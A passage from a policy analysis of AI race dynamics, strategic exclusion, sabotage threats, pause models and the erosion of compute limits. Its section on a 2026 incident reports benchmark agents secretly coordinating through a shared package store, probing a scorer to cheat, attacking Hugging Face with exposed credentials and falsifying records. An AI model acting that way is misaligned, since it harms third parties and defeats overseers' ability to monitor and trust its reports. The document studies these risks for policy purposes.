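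Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can sustain pacing at a fifth of the hazard they needed before. When the danger is moderate, pacing is stable only if each firm can see soon enough that its rival is racing. A firm that races for six months before its rival can see the results gains three months of full-speed progress over a rival advancing at half speed. Labs that hide more of their work to prevent copying could therefore make pacing harder, unless outside evaluators can report on unreleased models.

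The same equations suggest that a firm would gain more from racing if exclusion stopped its rival completely. This assumes that the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. When two equal firms race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β, because its rival's progress cancels part of its own. If the rival stands still, the other firm no longer has to fear losing, but its profits grow at the full rate α. In the example, it would keep racing until the hazard reached 1, even though two active rivals could have sustained pacing from 0.5.

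The firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profit. A government should care about much more, so a country without rivals might be more cautious than the lone firm. A footnote in the paper suggests the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Until someone models governments' aims directly, the result is better evidence about what an unrivalled company would do than about what an unrivalled country would do.

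The RAND model always has two states, but it can still show how exclusion might weaken the temptation to race. If a chip shortage meant that accelerating raised a country's chance of winning by 5 percentage points instead of 25, its gain from accelerating would fall from 2 points to 0.4. Holding back together would then be stable even with the low catastrophe penalty of 1. But the model gives both countries the same odds, whereas chip controls would limit only the follower's ability to accelerate, so the leader could be as tempted to race as before.

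### Sabotage and preventive attack

#### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Besides racing or holding back, an excluded country can try to stop the leader. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang (2025) expect states to do this if a rival makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

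A state has reason to interfere with a rival's bid for AI dominance because a successful rival may be able to dominate everyone else, and if the rival's developers lose control of their AI, other countries suffer too. Interference could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as hackers or insiders spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and then to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so they believe leading states already face this threat.

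To keep the stand-off between rival states stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance what would provoke them and how they would escalate. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and says inspections could help show that a project isn't a bid for dominance. The paper favours this approach over a voluntary moratorium, which nobody could rely on without a way to verify and enforce it. It still supports a form of exclusion, but one meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors rather than from rival states.

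Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage would make strategic exclusion dangerous whenever the rival saw it as a bid for monopoly, even if the leader only wanted time for safety. The same threat could help global pacing. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on this threat in its proposal to put each country's data centres within the other's reach.

#### Why the threat might fail

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that the threat to stop a rival's national AI effort is credible. Doing so could mean hitting hundreds of targets in the rival's homeland, which neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less drastic, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether they would be enough.

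Hidden projects make the problem worse, because an attack on known sites would leave them running. Even the threat of attack gives governments a reason to hide and scatter their chips. Inspectors would also find those chips harder to locate, so the threat of sabotage could undermine a later pacing agreement.

It is also unclear when to attack. AI capability has no obvious threshold like a first nuclear test, and outsiders struggle to tell training from ordinary use. Attacking early risks war over commercial software, but a government that waits for better evidence may be too late, because progress could be fastest at the end of takeoff. The RAND essay adds that a country might reach superintelligence before its rival strikes and then use it to block the attack. If so, the threat of attack would encourage the leader to hurry.

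In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use distinct hardware, watermarks or safety rules, so that outsiders could tell it from civilian AI. Companies would have a reason to join because those that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets. The cartel would make some military projects easier to recognise, but it wouldn't settle what to do about a civilian system powerful enough to transform a country's armed forces later.

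#### Why a government might attack anyway

A threat that is too weak to deter a rival could still end in an attack. Suppose a government thinks a rival's decisive lead would do it 100 points of harm and puts the chance of such a lead at 20%. An attack with a 50% chance of preventing the lead would avert an average of 10 points of harm, so attacking makes sense only if the expected harm from war is below 10 points. If new chip controls raise the government's estimate of the chance to 60%, the attack would avert an average of 30 points. Hidden sites reduce the benefit of attacking, and the risk of nuclear retaliation greatly increases the expected harm from war.

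Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Exclusion makes such a promise harder to believe. It may also weaken a follower's reasons not to attack. A follower that gets most of its progress by copying the leader would slow its own progress if it sabotaged the leader's labs, but this matters less once it is cut off from the leader's models and chips.

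This matters most in Taiwan, because AI depends heavily on the island's chip factories and its disputed status could draw the United States and China into war even without an AI race. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting.

They also give reasons to expect restraint. Many politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

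*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the choices of the United States and China when each can sabotage the other. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, yet in the basic version of the model each country does best by sabotaging the other. Destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. By contrast, repeated play could support restraint in the simpler model by Abraham and colleagues, so it may matter a great deal whether countries can attack each other between decisions. Root finds that accumulating risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI capabilities could eventually give both countries reasons to cooperate, particularly on keeping dangerous AI from others.

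#### Nuclear deterrence and the fear of losing it

Preventive attack makes much less sense if a country with nuclear weapons would remain safe after losing the race, as James Fearon argues it would in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a country with a much larger economy and stronger conventional forces couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves.

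If Fearon is right, both racing for dominance and attacking to prevent it rest largely on a mistake. His argument is less reassuring about superintelligence, whose abilities nobody can predict. It also doesn't cover other ways of losing, such as keeping a nuclear deterrent but becoming economically dependent on a rival. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack as readily as one that is right.

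The contributors disagree about whether slowing down would reduce this fear. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge their rivals, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security, and that competition may prevent the openness Kreps hopes for. Kreps's argument is a serious objection to a slowdown without inspections, which would prolong the uncertainty. It is weaker against global pacing with good monitoring, which would let each government see more of its rivals' progress.

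Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on AI projects. A country can protect and hide them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival through openness and shared technology. These methods can conflict, since hiding a project makes it harder to destroy but gives a rival more reason to suspect the worst. The threat of retaliation is also weak against covert sabotage that nobody can trace. Strategic exclusion rules out much of the reassurance because the leader withholds its best technology, but the leader could still let inspectors confirm that it was using its lead to slow down.

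In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States prepare to survive the race whatever its course, without trying to win it or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that could do this would have less to lose by coming second, so W would be lower and a pause easier to accept. But stronger defences would do little about loss of control, and a rival might see some of them as preparation for an attack.

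## Short-term risk under each policy

The case for slowing down depends largely on how likely developers are to lose control of AI before the takeoff period ends. Nobody can measure this likelihood directly, but an incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can already work together against their instructions for days before their developer notices.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents had discovered each other through a shared store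 of software packages, which they used as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Perhaps 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject strings obtained by an unintended method, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved deeper into its network. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

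The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined it because it might help the whole group cheat, and some ran experiments for the others even though this spoiled their own chances of passing. About 7% of the records contain commands or results that agents falsified, although the investigators found only small tests of this technique.

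According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July and also attacked one other service. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the incident doesn't test that forecast.

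The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had blamed one or two agents. It is still uncertain how much the incident reveals about AI in general. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out whether it was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

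For the test, OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and had switched off some of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is weaker evidence about how AI behaves in ordinary use. However, Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. A developer that misses an attack for eight days would also have little time to correct a much more capable system.

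### A model of the danger

To compare policies, Gan models catastrophe as a danger that changes from month to month:

danger per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

h is the danger of having a model of a given capability for a month, during which it may act against its developers' intentions at any time. k is the danger of each step up in capability, which arises because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Speed is the capability gained per month. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers, and adding about 0.7 to S halves them.

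Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader that goes through takeoff at full speed with no rival. If the monthly dangers add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so H is about 1.39 in this case. Half of H comes from having capable models and half from the steps between them. Three-quarters of H falls in the last three months of the takeoff.

Halving the speed of takeoff halves the monthly risk from advances in capability but doubles the number of months, so the total risk from advances stays the same. The total risk from having capable models increases because that risk lasts longer. A slowdown therefore lowers overall risk only if people learn enough about safety in the extra time to offset this increase.

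In the model, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts all later danger by about 64%. A leader that pauses and moves its research compute to safety learns about twice as fast, so a year of research cuts later danger by about 89%. These rates come from the AI Futures Project's guess about how well a cap on risk would work. Nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

### What pauses and exclusion achieve

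For the main results, Gan assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff, perhaps because its AI can then protect everyone. The risk is often much higher if the rival's development stays dangerous after that. In the table, countries that pause continue their safety research. The last column scales all the dangers down so that an unpaced leader without a rival faces a 25% risk instead of 75%.

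| Policy | Chance of catastrophe, 75% starting risk | Chance of catastrophe, 25% starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 28% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 7% |
| Leader uses exclusion and pauses alone for 13–15 months | 18–24% | 4–6% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | 6% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 1.4% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 0.5% |

A 12-month pause agreed with the rival lowers the risk by only two percentage points more than pausing alone for the same time. The main advantage of joint pacing is that it can last longer than 12 months. A leader pausing alone would lose its lead after that point.

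The figures for the longer pauses assume that the agreement outlasts the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If China needed only nine months to catch up, the agreement would end after about eight months. That is no later than a pause by the leader alone would end, so joint pacing would lose its main advantage.

Exclusion also helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. If the leader pauses for only 12 months, slowing the follower's research or halving diffusion lowers the risk from 29% to 25–28%. If the leader pauses for the extra months as well, the risk falls to 18–24%, with the lowest figure coming from halving diffusion.

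Exclusion achieves much less if the leader doesn't slow down at all. In this scenario, even removing the follower completely would lower the risk by only five points, from 80% in a race between two countries to 75% for a leader alone at full speed. Gan's percentages also leave out war and sabotage, which exclusion could make more likely.

A slower takeoff makes the pauses less effective. If takeoff at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the risk would be 87% in a race, 49% with the best pause by the leader alone, and 10% with a 36-month joint pause. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the follower, because Gan assumes that it learns about safety more slowly than the leader. If the agreement also made the follower match the leader's safety research, the risk would fall to 1.5%.

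### The race between companies at home

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three domestic companies with no foreign competitor. Each wants the commercial prize for finishing first and gives too little weight to the danger it creates for the others. They spend half their compute on capability research, and the risk is 75%.

A rule that limited this share for all three could cut the risk to 6%, but takeoff would last 69 months, far longer than a foreign rival would need to catch up. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%. The risk is lower, at 29%, if the leader pauses for 12 months, mainly because a pausing leader moves its research compute to safety, while the rule leaves safety research at 5% of compute.

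Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less. If a single company almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. More safety work also reduces the risk less if companies are free to race. If all three raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they also speed up, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be about 4%. A government that excludes its rivals therefore still needs a rule for its own companies if it wants to use its lead to reduce the risk.

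### How much depends on the starting risk

The 75% figure is an illustration from the AI Futures Project's proposal, not a measurement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites lower estimates, including 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the 75% figure because they include futures without a full-speed takeoff.

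With a 25% starting risk, the policies in the table keep the same order, because all the dangers shrink in proportion. But a long delay has a much smaller benefit. Going from a 12-month pause by the leader alone to a 36-month joint pause lowers the risk by about six points, compared with about 27 at the higher starting risk. In the model of three companies, the gap between racing and the common rule falls from 69 points to 21. The pauses take just as long, so people who accept the lower starting risk have more reason to consider the downsides of delay.

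An agreement would also be harder to sustain, because cooperation is worth less to each country when Gan runs the agreement game with the scenario's own risks and a 25% starting risk. An agreement can then hold for only 0.1 months at the main monitoring cost, and for 5.3 months at half that cost. A government that thinks the danger is moderate may therefore prefer a short pause of its own, or more safety research without a pause.

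### When delay lowers risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a simple test for a short pause, assuming that development later continues along the same path. Another month of waiting lowers the total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. At the start of takeoff, m is 0.086 and A is 1.39, so the benefit is about 0.12. The cost, w, is only about 0.002, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

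The comparison reverses late in takeoff, because the current model is already dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. With ordinary safety research, a pause lowers the risk only if it starts before month 15.9 of an 18-month takeoff. Moving research compute to safety extends that cutoff to month 16.7.

If developers learn nothing from safety research, m is zero and waiting only adds danger. A rule that steadily slows development, for a total delay of one year, would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An early pause could still lower it by 4.7 points, because compute would keep growing and the developer would later pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This assumes that a large jump in capability is no more dangerous than the same gain made slowly. If sudden jumps are more dangerous, the extra compute could make the pause increase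 the risk instead.

Weak safety research also makes it harder to know how long a lead a country needs. Keeping the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling takes 12 months of delay in the main scenario, 25 if safety research is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. Even the strongest form of exclusion that Gan tests allows a pause of only about 15 months, so a government couldn't promise to stay both under that ceiling and ahead of its rival.

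#### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for late in takeoff, when rushing is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan finds that better research tools alone don't justify waiting. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, a 12-month pause still works best at the start, because what researchers learn early protects every later model.

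If research becomes three times as productive, but half of what researchers learned from weaker models stops applying over the course of takeoff, the best time to start a pause changes to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 30% from pausing at the start. Since nobody knows when takeoff will become most dangerous, starting early seems safer, unless weak models teach researchers very little.

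#### Slowing late while a rival races

A racing rival strengthens the case for slowing early. Gan tests two rules for the leader: a ceiling on its monthly risk and a requirement that its researchers use only older models. Without a rival, these rules lower the risk from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. If a follower races at full speed, they raise the global risk above the 80% of an ordinary race.

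| Rule for the leader | Global risk | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Researchers use older models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

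The first two rules slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, so the follower nearly catches up at a very dangerous stage while knowing less about safety than the leader. This makes the leader's AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but the follower's much more likely to. Limits on compute shares spread the delay throughout takeoff and increase safety research.

These results are a warning against using such rules alone, but they don't rule out using them in an agreement. If the follower also had to slow down, it couldn't catch up in this way. Exclusion could also help by keeping the follower further behind. The AI Futures Project accepts that spending more time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models.

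The leader can also reduce risk without slowing down. In the table, moving compute from customers to safety lowers the global risk from 80% to 57%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect for a leader without a rival. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, and the developer uses more of the safety compute early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. The leader can do this without a longer lead or the rival's consent, though companies would lose revenue.

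### Misuse

Gan counts misuse as part of the danger of capable models but leaves out how many people have access to them, which largely determines the risk of misuse.

The earlier example of countries A and B shows how the two policies differ. Suppose that at step 12, AI can carry out a major cyberattack for someone with little skill. A keeps its model behind safeguards, while B publishes its model's weights as soon as it reaches that step.

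| Policy | Month when A reaches step 12 | Month when B publishes | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Strategic exclusion (B at half speed) | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Global pacing (both at half speed) | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Unilateral pacing (A at half speed) | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Exclusion and global pacing delay publication by the same amount here. Exclusion leaves more time between the first dangerous model and the published one, and A could use its own model during those 18 months to find and fix weaknesses in software. Global pacing gives everyone six more months before any dangerous model exists, which also protects against theft from A and misuse by A's customers. Unilateral pacing does worst, though B would publish later if it learned mostly by copying A.

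Excluding rivals from chips or knowledge does nothing to stop criminals who use the leader's own products. It also helps less if the excluded country's companies keep their models private, because there is then no publication to delay. Under global pacing, if the limit takes effect after models have become useful for attacks, people can keep misusing those models throughout the slowdown. The parties would then need rules on access and publication as well as a limit on new capabilities.

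Defenders also have to use the extra time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with credentials left exposed on the internet, a weakness that ordinary security work can fix. Biological weapons may be harder to defend against, because new vaccines and better detection take longer to put in place than a software update. For biological misuse, delaying the first dangerous model is worth more, and a longer gap before publication may not be enough.

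## Long-term risk under each policy

If the leader pauses for a year and then finishes takeoff first, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 29%, compared with 80% in a race. Both figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has finished takeoff. If it doesn't, the follower still has to go through the same dangerous period, and the leader's head start only changes when that happens.

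### After the leader arrives first

Gan also calculates the risk if both countries go through takeoff to the end.

| Policy | Catastrophe before the first country finishes | Catastrophe at any point until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
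| Leader uses 0.85% for capability research and 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |

If the leader pauses, 65 of the 94 percentage points of risk come from the period after the leader has safely finished. The follower's takeoff is so dangerous because Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as a leader at full speed. In a race, the leader's AI carries a 75% risk, and the combined risk is 99%. The follower's AI therefore cuts the chance of survival from 25% to 1%, which means it must carry a risk of about 96% on its own.

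These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the leader's risk at full speed is 75%. If it were 25%, and all the other risks shrank in proportion, the total risk would be about 60% in a race, 44% after the leader's pause and 28% after the joint pause.

A leader that uses only 0.85% of its compute for capability research has one of the worst results in the middle column and the best result in the last column. Its takeoff lasts almost four years, and the follower finishes at about the same time. The follower gets most of its progress by copying, so it also moves slowly and has more time to learn about safety. So if the leader's AI can protect everyone when it arrives, the leader should use one pause well and then finish first. Otherwise, a slower pace for both countries is safer.

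Gan tests chip controls and limits on diffusion only under the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger. Without that assumption, these measures might still help, because slowing the follower gives it more time to learn before each step. But they would only delay the follower's takeoff, and the follower might know less about safety when it begins than if it had been able to learn from the leader.

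#### The value of sharing safety knowledge

The total risk falls a long way if the follower becomes better at safety:

| Follower's safety knowledge | Both race | Leader pauses for 12 months | Leader uses 7.7% for capability research and 25% for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows half as fast as a full-speed leader's | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| Grows as fast as a full-speed leader's | 94% | 62% | 51% |
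| Grows half as fast, but the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress | 94% | 47% | 35% |

A leader that pauses learns about twice as fast as usual, so adopting its work helps the other country more than matching the leader's ordinary effort would. In a race, sharing achieves little because the leader hasn't learned enough to make either country safe. Combining sharing with a slowdown is therefore worth much more than sharing alone.

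Safety knowledge may be hard to transfer in practice, because the leader's methods may not work on the follower's models and the follower may suspect a trick. But a leader that has finished takeoff no longer fears losing the race, so it has less reason to keep safety methods secret, even if they also improve capability. It could then offer far more help than it could have risked earlier, though years of exclusion would make the follower less likely to trust the offer.

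A government that relies on strategic exclusion must eventually choose between permanently keeping its rival away from dangerous AI and helping the rival develop it safely.

### What permanent exclusion would require

Exclusion usually aims to keep a rival a certain distance behind, but preventing the rival's takeoff would require keeping it below a fixed level of capability, which gets harder every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could train a model as capable as today's best in about 19 months, even with no new chips. It would need the improved methods, but many of those spread through papers and staff.

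The leader would have to cut the rival's usable compute about sixfold every year just to keep it from advancing. It would also have to stop the rival from making its own chips, and eventually do the same to every other country that came within reach of the frontier. Ordinary export controls can't do this, so the leader would need inspections, sabotage or force, and would have to keep using them after the rival had nothing left to lose by resisting.

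Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that a lead in AI lasts. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that governments shouldn't give up safety rules for such a brief advantage. His evidence comes from a period when AI did much less of the research. A country that finished takeoff first might pull so far ahead that copying no longer worked, and it could then use its AI to find and stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Gan's lower figures are right only if roughly this happens.

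#### The Cold War record

The closest precedent is CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc from around 1950 until 1994. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from developing the most dangerous technology of the time. The Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and within the next decade it tested thermonuclear weapons and launched the first satellite.

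The export controls probably mattered more in computing. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which tied much of their industry to designs that were already several years old. The Soviet Union was still well behind in computers and microchips when it collapsed in 1991. Central planning may explain as much of that gap as the controls do.

CoCom also depended on allies that wanted to sell to the Soviet bloc. In the early 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian companies supplied the Soviet Union with advanced milling machines and the equipment to control them. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

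CoCom's controls lasted for more than 40 years, so a determined alliance can exclude a rival for decades. But at best they kept the Soviet Union behind, which was useful for keeping a military advantage but would be much less useful if a rival ten years behind still went through a dangerous takeoff ten years later. The United States also negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while CoCom was operating, so it never relied on exclusion alone. The policy ended because the Soviet Union collapsed, and a government can't plan on that happening to a rival.

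### Unchecked power

A leader able to stop every dangerous project could probably also dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace the system of independent states with a hierarchy. Permanent exclusion would reduce the danger from rival projects, but it would also remove the rivals that might limit the leader's power.

The country that wins may not control the AI. Scher and colleagues expect that on the current path a private company would build superintelligence, perhaps with government partners, and that one to ten people might control it. Past dictators needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government or company whose AI did those jobs would have much less to fear from a mutiny or a strike.

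Supporters of exclusion can reply that someone will get this technology first, and that a democracy with courts, elections and a free press is the safest candidate. This is a strong argument against letting a dictatorship win, but it is less reassuring about the winner's own leaders, because courts and voters have to limit those leaders' power before the leaders can ignore them. A lead helps only if the country uses some of the extra time to decide who may give the AI orders and who can overrule those orders.

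Another answer is to have more than one winner. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence partly so that more companies and countries share power over it. But each extra project could also go wrong, which is why adding a second country raises the risk in Gan's race from 75% to 99%. Sharing power is therefore much safer if all the projects stay below a common limit while researchers work on safety.

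Winning could also make the leader careless. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could lead to complacency, much as decades without nuclear war have made deterrence look permanently safe. They add that an AI that serves its makers well at first may later stop doing so, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. An excluded rival with little safety knowledge could build such systems.

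### How limits on compute wear out

The same efficiency gains that undermine exclusion also undermine global pacing. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then after three years developers can get the same capability from about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. To keep capability at its original level, the parties would have to lower the limit more than 200-fold.

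The chips needed for a forbidden run would also become much easier to hide. The next table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would be needed to complete such a run in 90 days. It also includes the slower rate of three times a year, which Scher and colleagues take from older research.

| Years after the agreement | H100s needed if efficiency triples each year | H100s needed if it rises sixfold each year |
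|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 |
| 5 | 130 | 4 |

At the start, inspectors would look for something the size of a large data centre. After three years at the faster rate, the chips for the run would fit in a small room. After five, the run would need fewer than the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored sites.

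Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $210,000 in three years. At first only a few companies and governments could afford to break the limit, but a university department soon could.

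A limit on tested capability wouldn't need to tighten in this way, but the number of people able to build a forbidden model would still grow, and inspectors would have to find them all.

#### How fast efficiency really improves

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then estimated how much of the improvement came from extra compute by comparing larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama models, and attributed the rest to better methods. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, while Llama 3.1, the result they trust least, implies a twentyfold gain. The full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year.

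Their method also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. If small runs improve more slowly, dangerous training would become possible on ordinary computers later than the table shows.

An agreement could also slow the improvement itself. The past trend comes from a period when companies kept hiring researchers and buying more chips for experiments. Scher and colleagues would support their research ban by allowing medium-sized training runs only if they use approved methods. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

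A ban would have to work well for a long time. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, a gain equal to almost two years of progress at the older rate. Another discovery like that, or a form of AI that needs far less compute than current methods, could come with little warning. Research bans can probably make a compute limit last longer, but planning on it lasting decades would be unwise.

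### When a pause ends suddenly

Chips that companies keep buying during a pause could make the restart very fast. In Gan's model, takeoff becomes shorter the longer the pause lasts:

| Length of pause | Length of a full-speed takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month |

Better algorithms would shorten takeoff further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that people would have had no chance to learn from living with intermediate levels of AI. Gan's estimate of a 2.3% risk after a three-year joint pause already accounts for a restart this fast. In that estimate, three years of safety research outweigh the faster pace. But the estimate leaves out any extra danger from sudden jumps. Researchers with a month to notice a new kind of misbehaviour will miss things they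 would have found in a year.

If the pause ends as planned, the parties can avoid the jump by raising the compute limit gradually, as Finke suggests. An unplanned collapse is harder to prepare for, and the most reliable protection is to have fewer chips. Scher and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which governments dismantle existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this because people would lose the use of existing AI. Limiting the growth in chips would sacrifice less of that use and still remove much of the danger.

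#### Secret projects

A secret project could also end a pause. Bostrom worries that a ban could drive research underground or into less scrupulous countries. He warns that an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where the public would see less of it and developers might care less about safety.

In the agreement's first years, a project large enough to reach the frontier would be fairly easy to find. As the compute needed shrank, governments would have more reason to suspect one another, even if nobody was cheating. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between the risk that someone else is secretly building superintelligence and the risk of leaving the agreement to build it themselves. A hidden team would still have to work with few chips and little outside help, so governments wouldn't need to treat every rumour as an emergency. But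 if they could no longer tell rumours from real projects, the agreement would probably not survive a crisis.

### Who would control the inspectors?

A limit on AI development has to be enforced on more people every year. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarian government among the ways a pause could go wrong. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse centralised data centres, records of training runs and lists of AI researchers. A government could call a political opponent's work forbidden research, or use inspections to steal from competitors.

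They reply that uncontrolled development is more likely to lead to tyranny, because it could hand superintelligence to a few people before anyone has agreed on how to restrain them. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

This defence is convincing while inspectors deal with a few hundred large data centres, because their job then resembles nuclear inspection and most people would never meet them. The defence is much weaker if dangerous training can run on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead. Restricting research also limits freedom, but for far fewer people.

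### The cost of delay

#### Growth against survival

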